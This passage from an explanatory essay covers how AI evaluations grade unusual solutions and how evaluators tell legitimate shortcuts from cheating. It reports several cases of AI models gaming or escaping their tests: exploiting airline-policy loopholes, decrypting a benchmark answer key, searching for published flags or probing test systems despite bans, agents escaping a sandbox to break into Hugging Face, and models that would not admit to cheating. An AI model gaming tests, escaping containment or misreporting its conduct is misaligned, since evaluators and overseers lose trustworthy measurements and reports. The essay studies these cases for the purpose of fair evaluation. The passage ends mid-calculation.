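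A rise from 9 to 12 could be chance, but a larger comparison points the same way. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the models' average error was 7.9% without a solution and 8.4% with the correct one. So the official solution helped the models catch bad answers but not recognize good ones.

### Must an alternative agree with the reference?

Having several reference solutions reduces the problem, because an unusual solution is more likely to resemble one of them. For *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected many solutions to each olympiad problem from an online forum. A model groups these by their main ideas and finds the group closest to the solution it has to mark. It then breaks a reference solution from that group into main steps, divides seven points among them and marks the solution.

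This method worked much better than asking the model for a mark directly. On proofs from the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad, the average error fell from 2.32 to 1.26 points when the marking scheme used milestones, which are intermediate statements that the solver can prove in any way. Adding a reference solution without a scheme reduced the error only to 2.27. But the matching step has to assign every solution to one of the groups, so a solution unlike all of them is still marked against a reference that does not fit it.

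RefGrader has four rules for a main step that differs from the reference:

- It must provide an equivalent insight into the problem and lead towards the same type of resolution.
- The steps that depend on it must still be valid.
- It must not contradict key facts in the reference solution, and any different intermediate results must be consistent with that solution.
- The solver must develop it fully. An incomplete alternative step earns nothing, even if the central idea is right.

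The rule against contradictions is fair in principle, because a solution that really contradicts a correct reference must contain an error. But real contradictions can be hard to recognize. RefGrader's instructions list different values for the same quantity as a contradiction, but two people who put the origin in different places will get different coordinates for the same point, and both can be right. A grader has to translate one solution into the other's terms before comparing them.

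The reference also has to be correct, and RefGrader tells the grader that it is guaranteed to be. But the prompt for sorting the forum posts instructs the model to keep attempts that may be incorrect, and to choose each group's representative for brevity, originality and good typesetting. Unless someone has already removed the wrong posts, a contradiction between the reference and the solution being graded shows only that one of them is wrong.

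The rule that requires an equivalent insight is harder to defend. A proof can be valid without sharing an idea with any other proof. An original solution may avoid the difficulty that the reference's main idea overcomes, so that it has no equivalent insight. If the rule is read literally, the solver loses the points for that insight because they found an easier way.

Under the completeness rule, a solver who gets halfway along the reference route might earn three or four points, while one who gets halfway along another valid route earns none. Some caution is reasonable, because nobody knows that the second route leads to a solution until somebody finishes it. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that partial credit is ambiguous when the grader cannot solve the problem by the solver's approach. It would be fairer to send a promising unfinished alternative to an expert than to give it zero.

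RefGrader's better average does not establish whether these four rules are fair, because the researchers compared different kinds of scheme but did not test the grader with and without the rules.

### Defensible answers in law exams

Alternative solutions matter even more in law exams, because lawyers can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts. As Nagl explains in *SoK* (2026), a review of research on marking law exams, German courts do not let an examiner mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Examiners may still give it fewer points than a stronger solution. They must not penalize an error again in later steps that are wrong only because of that error.

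Even a careful marking scheme can break these rules. Nagl imagines a case with two questions, A worth four points and B worth six, where B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no never reaches B. Marking that candidate out of ten penalizes a legitimate answer, but marking out of four and scaling up gives full marks for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner must decide how to compare the two paths, and that the scheme should record why a step is absent.

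Mathematics marking schemes have similar gaps when a shortcut avoids the need for a lemma worth three points. A complete proof makes the decision easier, because it deserves full marks however short it is. A mathematician grading a partial solution faces the same choice as the law examiner.

Nagl found no tests of how automatic graders of legal answers handle alternative paths or follow-on errors. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped to create, a model's marks correlated fairly well with the average marks of three humans (0.76, where 1 is perfect). But its marks differed most from theirs on presentation and on results that candidates had reached by a different route from the reference. This limited evidence suggests that a grader can agree well with human markers overall and still mark unusual answers poorly.

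Even with detailed criteria, a model can make the opposite error and give high marks to flawed work. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a model marked three AI-written legal judgments using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

### Right answers that excuse bad reasoning

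A grader who knows the final answer is right may read the reasoning too charitably. School examiners guard against this by giving an answer mark for the result and a separate method mark for the working. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) applies this distinction to 20,964 explanations that real students wrote for 15 multiple-choice mathematics questions, whose wrong options correspond to known misconceptions. About 60% of the responses had a right answer and sound reasoning, and 1.6% had a right answer based on a misconception.

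These figures imply that a grader who approved the reasoning behind every right answer would be correct about 97% of the time but would catch no misconceptions. A grader who looked for flawed reasoning would have the same problem as METR's detector of clue use. Only 61 of the study's 3,702 test responses combined a right answer with flawed reasoning, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

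Some of the explanations are too short to judge, so *The Correct Answer Trap* adds a category for right answers that need clarification. With only two options, a grader must either fault a student who was merely brief or accept unclear reasoning as sound. The category would also be useful for unusual solutions, since a step that looks like a gap to the grader may be obvious to someone who knows the method.

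Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models recognize flawed reasoning they wrote themselves. In one test, a model wrote a right answer with a deliberately bad justification, then judged the result. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the two steps, ten models averaged 0.58. When the answer was also wrong, the average was 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.24 with right answers and 0.74 with wrong ones, and GPT-5 scored −0.05 and 0.59. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with right answers than with wrong ones.

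This pattern fits the idea that right answers make bad reasoning harder to notice. But the test measures only whether a model agrees with itself. A model may have trouble writing a bad justification for a right answer, so its later verdict that the reasoning is fine could be correct. Agreement is also not a sign of reliability. In a medical comparison from the same study, the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

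### A coordinate solution marked in different ways

A short geometry problem shows how much the method of marking can matter. In triangle ABC, M is the midpoint of BC, and AM = BM. The task is to prove that the angle at A is a right angle.

The reference solution is synthetic, meaning it reasons directly about the figure. Since M is the midpoint, CM = BM = AM, so triangles ABM and ACM each have two equal sides. The angle between AB and AM therefore equals the angle at B, and the angle between AM and AC equals the angle at C, so the angle at A equals the sum of the other two. The three angles add up to 180°, so the angle at A is 90°.

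Suppose the marking scheme gives two points for the equal lengths, three for the equal angles and two for adding up the angles.

A solver uses coordinates instead, with M at (0, 0), B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). Since AM = BM = 1, it follows that x² + y² = 1. The slopes of AB and AC are y/(x + 1) and y/(x − 1), and their product is

y²/(x² − 1) = y²/(−y²) = −1,

so the two lines are perpendicular. The solver has divided by y² without saying why y is not zero. The omission is easy to repair: if y were zero, A would lie on the line BC and there would be no triangle.

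A second solver uses the same method but places A at (0, 1). The slopes are then 1 and −1, and their product is again −1. This solution looks even tidier, but it proves the result only for triangles in which AB = AC, because the solver was not free to choose A after fixing B and C.

These are the marks that each solution might receive:

| Way of marking | First solution: one missing remark | Second solution: one special case |
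|---|---|---|
| Strict comparison with the scheme | 2 | 2 |
| Blind, by a grader impressed by neat working | 7 | 7 |
| Milestones, without checking validity | 7 | 7 |
| Validity first, then milestones | 6 | 0 |

Strict comparison gives each coordinate solution two points for the equal lengths and nothing else, because neither mentions the angles. This penalizes the first solution for its method and gives the same score to the second, which is much worse. A literal reading of RefGrader's completeness rule could also deny the first solver the points for the central step because one remark is missing.

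For the milestone marking, the grader replaces the scheme's three items with results that any method could reach: a usable condition on A, a relation between AB and AC, and the right angle. Both solutions appear to reach all three, but a grader who first checks validity will see that the second never deals with a general triangle. It earns nothing if the scheme, like ProofBench's for the polynomial problem, gives no credit for particular examples. The first solution reaches every milestone and loses one point for the missing remark.

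A careful blind reader could also arrive at 6 and 0, but blind marking is risky because many automatic graders are not that careful.

### A procedure for unexpected solutions

The first reading should be blind, because a reference can make a grader reject correct work. In studies, automatic graders were less accurate without help, but mostly in assigning partial credit. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a model without a reference could separate complete solutions from incomplete ones quite well, though it struggled to score the incomplete ones. It makes sense to use the blind reading to look for errors and the scheme to assign points. None of these studies tested the following sequence as a whole, so an evaluator should try it on solutions with known marks first.

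1. Write the scheme in terms of results where possible, so that a solver can earn the points by any method. Then test the grader with a few prepared solutions, as Nagl recommends. A valid alternative should keep its credit, and the same solution with a decisive reason removed should lose some.
2. Check validity without the reference, the scheme or the expected answer. Ask the grader to list the claims that the solution relies on, explain why each one follows, and identify the first that does not. The verdict can be valid, invalid or in need of clarification. A proof that a computer can check does not need this step.
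3. Compare the solution with the reference. If they seem to contradict each other, first make sure that they use the same definitions and coordinates. Then test the disputed claim on a small case, without assuming that the reference is right.
4. Give full marks to a complete and valid solution, even if it reaches none of the milestones. For any other solution, match what the solver has actually proved to the milestones and deduct for each flaw only once. Ignore attempts that the solver has clearly abandoned.
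5. Send the solution to an expert if the blind reading and the scheme lead to different verdicts, if the grader can't match a promising partial solution to any milestone, or if a step needs clarification. The expert should read the solution before seeing the other marks, because Nagl cites evidence that markers drift towards a mark they have already seen.
6. Have the expert mark a random sample of the remaining solutions too. In the physics study, five models from five companies sometimes all gave zero to the same correct answer, so agreement between automatic graders does not make a mark safe.
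7. If the expert accepts a new method, add it to the scheme and mark the earlier solutions again. Otherwise, the first solver to use the method may receive a lower mark than the second.

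## Telling a legitimate shortcut from a cheat

Sometimes a model gets a result by bypassing the task. Its reasoning may be sound and easy to follow, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the shortcut was legitimate. AI tests often have no written rule about this, so people who read the same log can reach opposite verdicts.

### The basic economy ticket

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, produced such a case on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests. In the airline section, the model plays a service agent who must follow the airline's written policy. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later, but the policy does not allow flight changes on those tickets, so the correct response under the benchmark is to refuse.

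Claude noticed another rule, which lets passengers on any ticket change cabin. It planned to upgrade the customer out of basic economy and then change the flights, which the policy permits for every other class of ticket. The customer would pay the difference. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

Anthropic has described the behaviour in two different ways. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the company calls the plan "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it was scored as a failure because the benchmark had not anticipated it. Anthropic adds that customers want this kind of creative problem solving, but concedes that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in a way its author did not intend. In the model's system card, a technical document, Anthropic instead writes of Claude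 "exploiting technical loopholes", even where this conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy.

The favourable reading has good support. The policy permitted each step, and the customer paid for a more flexible ticket, which airlines sell to people whose plans may change. A human agent who knew the rules well might have suggested the same thing. The expected refusal would have left the customer stranded and the airline with less money.

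But an airline that bars changes to its cheapest tickets presumably wants those bookings to stay fixed, and the rule does little if every passenger can avoid it by upgrading first. The cabin rule is also ambiguous. It allows passengers to "change cabin without changing the flights", which could mean that they may change cabin only if they keep the same flights.

Some versions of the plan are harder to defend because, according to the system card, the sequence could end with a downgrade. A passenger who upgrades and keeps the better seat has bought some flexibility, but one who downgrades after changing the flights has a basic economy ticket for new dates, which the policy was supposed to prevent. Claude also found a second loophole. It cancelled a booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

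Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour, because Claude called one customer's bereavement heartbreaking in its written reasoning. Even if Claude did act out of empathy, that would not show that the airline had agreed to the change.

Anthropic also tried a clearer policy, which said that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones. Claude then stopped using the loopholes, which suggests that it had been exploiting a gap in the text and would respect the purpose once someone stated it. The experiment can't show what the original policy meant, because the rewritten one is a different policy. Anthropic advises companies to write down the outcome they want to prevent, as well as the method.

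The way graders treat such cases can change how models compare. In Anthropic's corrected version of the airline section, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70.0% to 77.4%. The corrections also dealt with several other faults in the tasks and the grading, so these figures don't show how much the loopholes contributed. Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own models, although it sent the changes to the benchmark's developers. Anthropic recommends against using the section to compare models.

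### What the designer wanted

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described specification gaming as the flip side of AI ingenuity. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An agent that searches widely for ways to reach a goal will find some that its designer never considered. People call such a solution creative if it achieves what the designer wanted and specification gaming if it meets only the stated goal, though the search that led to it may be exactly the same in both cases.

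The distinction between a legitimate shortcut and a cheat hardly matters in board games. When the program AlphaGo surprised expert go players with its move 37 in 2016, nobody could accuse it of gaming the specification, because the rules of go define winning completely. But an airline policy or a benchmark covers only part of what its author wants, so an evaluator has to find out what the author was trying to achieve.

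The US standards agency NIST bases its definition of cheating on this kind of intention. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, so that its solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". They describe two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. In 4.8% of the logs from one set of hacking tasks, the model succeeded by grader gaming, crashing a server instead of exploiting the flaw that the task was about.

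On a companion page, NIST explains that a model can cheat in this sense even if it breaks no explicit rule and doesn't understand what the evaluator expected. That definition is reasonable for measurement, because a score can be misleading whether or not anyone is to blame. But most readers take "cheating" as a judgement of the model's conduct, which NIST's definition doesn't support on its own.

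### Answers the model was not meant to see

A test-setter's intentions are easier to establish when a model obtains the answers to the test, because an answer key is off limits even if no written rule says so. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the model worked out that it was being evaluated, identified the test and obtained answers from the protected key. This took considerable skill, but BrowseComp was not designed to measure that skill.

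Anthropic corrected the scores in March 2026 after an improved detection system found more unintended solutions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports in a changelog that Anthropic marked three more answers wrong in the model's best single-agent run, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran 11 affected questions. Eight of the answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. When Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only five of 11 answers were still right.

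Of the 22 rerun answers, 13 were still correct without the leaks, so marking all 22 wrong would have understated what the models could do, and leaving them all marked correct would have overstated it. The changelog doesn't separate deliberate attempts to get the answer key from searches that happened to turn up a leaked answer. In a test of web searching, a model might find a leaked answer without trying to avoid the work.

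METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In June 2026, it detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model gained information about hidden tests, and in another it obtained material that revealed the expected answer.

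METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and got estimates ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270, none of which it considered robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the general trend in AI progress, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure was not believable. METR also warned that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

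### An audit of 1,518 hacking attempts

In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues directly tested the effect of instructions. They used Cybench, a benchmark of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text called the flag. The challenges come from past competitions and have published solutions.

The researchers gave 23 challenges of medium difficulty to 22 models from seven companies. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, making 1,518 runs. The researchers excluded 23 of these because one model, Grok 4.20, had mostly stopped without trying anything. The models could run programs and search the web. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every log for cheating, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

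The researchers report the ordinary pass rate and the clean solve rate, which is the share of tasks a model passes with no sign of forbidden or unintended help.

| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Pass rate | Clean solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately; do not search for the solution or read the flag from the test system | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
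| A detailed list of banned actions, with a warning of monitoring and automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Without any instructions about cheating, 78 of the 210 passes involved some. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, but only two of them cleanly.

It is debatable whether the models were cheating in that first condition. Their instructions did not rule out searching the web, and the researchers had given them a search tool. Of the 167 runs counted as attempts to cheat, 161 involved a web search. A model given a search tool and told to find a flag has some reason to think it is allowed to look for a published solution. Security professionals also have good reason to check whether someone has already described a weakness.

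The searches still spoil the measurement. Cybench is meant to show whether a model can find and exploit a weakness, and a model with a published solution doesn't need to do either. The auditors drew a sensible line for this purpose by allowing searches for general techniques and counting searches for the particular challenge or competition as cheating. The models cheated by NIST's definition, but "unintended help" is a fairer description of their conduct because nobody had given them a rule against these searches.

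The third condition, which added a detailed ban and a warning, is better evidence about conduct. Models still tried something on the banned list in 43 of 506 runs, and in seven of those the model mentioned the instruction in its reasoning and then broke it. Eight of the 22 models passed at least one challenge by using a banned method. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which a model looked for answers inside its own test system rose from 15 to 20. Strict instructions therefore don't remove the need to keep the answers out of reach.

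In a shorter post with the same title as the paper, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) calls the clean solve rate "the honest capability measure". In the first condition, this rate probably understates capability, because a model that looked up the solution might have been able to solve the challenge without it. The auditors also judged a search by what the model was looking for, so a model that searched for a solution, found nothing and then solved the challenge itself would not get a clean solve.

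When the instructions ruled out such searches, the clean solve rate rose by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean solves to 20, which is unlikely to be luck, since the researchers estimate that one model's result can vary by about four challenges by chance. The 36.0% from the second condition is a better estimate of what the models could do unaided than the 41.5% or the 26.1% from the first.

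In earlier work, Hamin and Edelman found that cheating had produced a successful solution in 0.3% of NIST's Cybench logs, a figure NIST gives as a lower bound. The closest equivalent in the new audit is 78 of 506 runs in the first condition, or about 15%. The two teams used different models, rules and definitions, so an evaluator should not assume that a cheating rate from one test setup applies to another.

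### Questions that separate the cases

The evaluator can start by asking whether anyone had forbidden the path. An explicit rule binds the model even if the rule seems pointless, which settles the third Cybench condition. A path that no rule forbids may still be a cheat, because nobody can list every way around a task. For example, schools don't tell pupils not to break into the office where the exam papers are kept, but a pupil who did so to see the papers would still be cheating.

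A grader can therefore ask whether the person who set the task would accept the path if they knew about it. Most examiners would accept an unexpected proof, but hardly any would accept an answer copied from the key. The people responsible may disagree, however. The developers of τ²-bench expected a refusal, while an airline might welcome the extra fare. Task-setters can also change their minds to suit the result, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in its model when it declared the upgrade legitimate. The most reliable answer comes from a statement of purpose written before the test, or from a judge who does not know which model is involved.

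A path can be permissible and still fail to use the ability that the task measures. A calculator is fine in most physics exams, but it ruins a test of mental arithmetic. Hacking tests have the opposite problem, because breaking into the test system is cheating but can require the skills being tested. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, but it was not a legitimate way to take the test.

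Finally, the evaluator should ask whether the model disclosed what it did. Disclosure lets people decide whether to rely on the result, though it doesn't turn a cheat into a solution. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them, and so seemed to know that users did not want them to cheat.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the finding slightly differently, saying that the models acknowledged less than half the time that what they had done was impermissible. A model could describe its actions truthfully and still insist that they were within the rules, so an evaluator should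 ask separately what the model did and whether it was allowed.

The table applies all four questions to the cases. The judgements in the last column are open to dispute, especially for the airline.

| Case | Forbidden? | Would the task-setter accept it? | Does it use the ability measured? | Did the model disclose it? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: upgrade, then change the flights | Not by the letter of the policy | Disputed | Yes for solving the customer's problem; doubtful for following policy | The plan is in its written reasoning | Defensible shortcut under an unclear policy |
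| Airline: upgrade, change the flights, downgrade | Not by the letter of the policy | Probably not | Doubtful for following policy | Unclear | Loophole |
| BrowseComp: answers from the key | By any normal understanding of a test | No | No | Unclear | Cheat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: hidden tests and answers | METR counts disallowed strategies and exploited bugs | No | No | Unclear, but METR noted a tendency to conceal misbehaviour | Cheat |
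| Cybench: web search with no ban | No | Not as a test of hacking | No | Visible in the log | Unintended help |
| Cybench: banned actions | Yes | No | Not for web searches; partly for probing the system | Seven runs mention the rule before breaking it | Cheat |

Whether a shortcut was prohibited and whether the model disclosed it mostly matter for judging the model's conduct, while whether it used the ability being tested matters for interpreting the score. An evaluator can therefore exclude passes that came from unrestricted searches on Cybench from an estimate of hacking ability without accusing the models of dishonesty.

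### Fail, void or report two numbers

After deciding that a run involved a cheat or unintended help, the evaluator has to score it. The choice can matter more than the difference between two models. These are the results of different choices for the first Cybench condition and for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them:

| Treatment of the affected runs | Cybench, all models | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
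|---|---|---|
| Count successes as successes | 41.5% | More than 270 hours |
| Count them as failures | 26.1% | About 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard them | 38.9% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Ban the shortcut, run again and count clean solves | 36.0% or 34.4%, depending on the wording | – |

The figure of 38.9% comes from leaving out all 167 runs with an attempt to cheat, which leaves 132 clean solves in 339 runs.

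METR normally counts a cheat as a failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. This practice is simple, and the model gains nothing by cheating. It suits cases where the rule was clear and the model broke it. The score is a cautious estimate of ability, because the model could have completed some of the failed tasks honestly. The practice is a poor choice for the airline upgrade, because a reader who saw only the failing score might conclude that Claude had not understood the policy, when it had read the policy very closely.

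Discarding the run, or voiding it, is neutral only under the strong assumption that the discarded tasks are no harder or easier than the rest. If a model mostly cheats when it is stuck, voiding removes tasks it would have failed and raises its score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, voiding also left METR without any data on several long tasks, which are the most useful for estimating a long time horizon. This is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

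Voiding a result makes more sense than failing it when the test itself was at fault. The Princeton leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results for one type of agent in December 2025, after its maintainers discovered that the agent's built-in examples came from the test set. The models had not chosen to look at the examples, so there was no reason to fail them, but their scores were meaningless.

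Reporting both the pass rate and the clean solve rate serves readers with different needs. A company that will give its agents web access may care mainly about the pass rate, as long as other people have published solutions to its problems. Someone estimating what a model could do against a new system needs the clean solve rate. Reporting both also helps make comparisons between models fair because, as NIST points out, counting loopholes as successes in effect penalizes models that follow the intent of the instructions.

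The drawback is that every log must be audited, though language models can do much of this work. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes reviewing models that can attach a separate "unintended solution" flag to a score. Someone who disagrees with the evaluator's definition of cheating can use the recorded flags to recalculate the results without repeating the test.

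Some evaluators now publish cheating rates as a separate result. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA also reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

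With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% may not mean much, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to dismiss. Evaluators can't use these rates to correct a score on another benchmark, because Gray Swan's definition covers more than false successes. In one of its examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The agent did free up the space, but it damaged the other team's work, and a clean solve rate would reflect that damage only if the evaluator had thought to count it.

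A low cheating rate also applies only to the conditions tested. In the first Cybench condition, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of challenges, more than any other model, but it made no attempts under the strictest instructions. A detector also finds only the cheating it can recognize. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

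Where practical, the best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again, as Anthropic did with the leaked BrowseComp answers. For the airline task, that means deciding what the policy is for. If the airline wants to prevent all changes to basic economy bookings, the policy should explicitly prohibit them, and an agent that gets around it should fail. If the airline is willing to sell an upgrade to a passenger who needs to travel later, the benchmark should give full marks to an agent that suggests one.

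## Testing whether an unusual path reflects insight

A model may reach a correct answer through valid reasoning and a legitimate method, but still take a strange path. The evaluator has to decide what would count as an insight before asking whether the model had one. People use the word for at least three things, and a model could have any of them without the others.

### Sudden, deep or new

The best-known scientific use of the term "insight" comes from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. He hung fruit out of their reach and left boxes and sticks nearby. After some failed attempts, and often a pause, an animal might drag a box under the fruit and climb on it. Köhler thought these abrupt, smooth solutions came from seeing the whole situation differently, which psychologists call restructuring, and not from trial and error.

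In the 1980s Janet Metcalfe measured how suddenly people solve problems. She asked them to rate every few seconds how close they felt to the answer. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems, but on puzzles that need a new way of looking at the problem, they stayed low until just before the solution.

An evaluator could imitate this by interrupting a model's reasoning at intervals and measuring how likely it is to give the right answer. But a late jump in that likelihood would be weak evidence of insight, because the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found are also sudden, and memory may explain many of them.

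Insight can also mean understanding why a solution works. A solver who cancels the sixes in 26/65 but refuses to in 26/63 has this kind of insight, whether the idea came suddenly or after a week of algebra. This sense is the most useful to an evaluator because a solver's understanding predicts what the solver will do next.

In the third sense, insight is the production of a new concept, so the evaluator has to ask who the concept is new to. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) uses creativity researcher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their creator and ideas that are new in human history. If a child works out that the numbers from 1 to 100 make 50 pairs that each add up to 101, the idea is new only to the child, but it may still show a good grasp of the sum. A model that produces the same written solution by repeating the trick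 from a textbook has done something much less impressive.

### Pigeons that solved Köhler's problem

In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons a version of the chimpanzees' task. They had trained the birds to push a small box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. The birds had also learned that flying at the banana earned nothing. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no spot on the floor. The pigeons looked back and forth between the banana and the box as if puzzled, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked.

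Nobody had trained the birds on the whole sequence, but they needed to have learned its parts. Birds that had learned to climb but not to push failed, as did birds that had learned to push but not towards a target.

Köhler's chimpanzees may also have combined things they had learned earlier. A sceptic can conclude that they had no insight either, but it is equally possible that human insight consists of such combinations. Sara Shettleworth's 2012 review, *Do Animals Have Insight, and What Is Insight Anyway?*, discusses this ambiguity. Researchers cannot tell what process produced a performance just because it looks insightful, so they need to know what the animal had learned before.

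Epstein's team knew that because they had done the training. An evaluator of a commercial language model usually doesn't know what was in the training data, which may include most published mathematics. The model could have learned every part of a surprising proof from that data. Combining the parts would still have some value, but the evaluator's surprise at the proof is a poor guide to how much the model contributed.

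### Four kinds of mathematical creativity

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that language models are good at combining known parts but that this is only some of what mathematicians do. The paper, from August 2026, distinguishes four ways in which new mathematics arises:

- Reflexive: someone turns an existing practice into an object of study. In 1936 Alan Turing did this with a clerk following a rulebook, and the result was the Turing machine.
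- Analogical: someone borrows a structure from science. Kolmogorov and Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to tell abstract dynamical systems apart.
- Problem-driven: new ideas come out of work on one problem. The result may be a single example or a whole theory, such as Galois's use of groups to explain which equations can be solved by a formula with roots.
- Bridging: someone connects distant fields. Sometimes the connection is there to be noticed, as when a trained network found a correlation between two kinds of measurement on knots. Sometimes a person has to build it, as mathematicians did when they proved a theorem explaining that correlation.

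Gangloff thinks these abilities probably don't substitute for one another. Current systems do well when the problem already specifies the kind of thing to look for, such as a set or a counterexample. They lack what Boden calls transformational creativity, the ability to invent a new kind of thing. Extra computing power would not help, because it would only let them search the same space more thoroughly.

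The paper presents this as a conjecture. Its main evidence is that almost all the headline discoveries made by autonomous AI systems had been examples or counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that breaks a rule, and a machine can keep guessing until it finds one.

That pattern lasted less than two months. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies only 78 of the results (21%) as counterexamples.

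The October results included some very general theorems. One showed that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Another showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck on that problem because they could not find a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but the model's proof doesn't use such a formula.

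These results remove most of the evidence for Gangloff's claim, but they don't refute it, because a general theorem can also come from recombining known ideas. People had posed all the problems, so the model did not have to decide what was worth studying. Leech and colleagues rate the zeta-function proof low on originality. The proof contains a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers with given properties, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that even the later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell.

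Other mathematicians are more generous. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, which people have yet to understand. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his own trick of replacing one geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thinks could hardly be further apart, and calls those solutions "deeply creative".

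Sauer's example is good evidence that a model can find where an unexpected tool applies. It is still recombination by Gangloff's standard, because the tool was Sauer's. But every new definition is built from older ones, as Gangloff concedes, so a determined sceptic could use that standard to call anything recombination. The paper suggests waiting, because a real concept should turn out to be short and make it possible to prove results that nobody could prove before, whereas a counterexample tends to be long and specific. The claim would fail if a system proposed "a new category of object" that later proved its worth. It is too early to apply that test to papers from October.

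A more immediate use of the taxonomy is to report results separately for each kind of creativity, so that evaluators don't mistake skill at finding examples for skill at inventing concepts.

### How much an unusual path changes the odds

To judge whether a model grasps why its solution works, an evaluator can treat each observation as evidence and calculate how far it should change the odds. Under Bayes's rule,

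new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation with insight / chance of it without insight).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. These assumptions are invented to show how the calculation works:

- One in ten valid solutions to problems of this sort comes from insight, so the odds start at 1 to 9.
- An unusual path is twice as likely with insight, for example 40% against 20%.
- Success on fresh variants of the problem is nine times as likely with insight, for example 90% against 10%.

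Out of 1,000 valid solutions, the evaluator would then expect these numbers:

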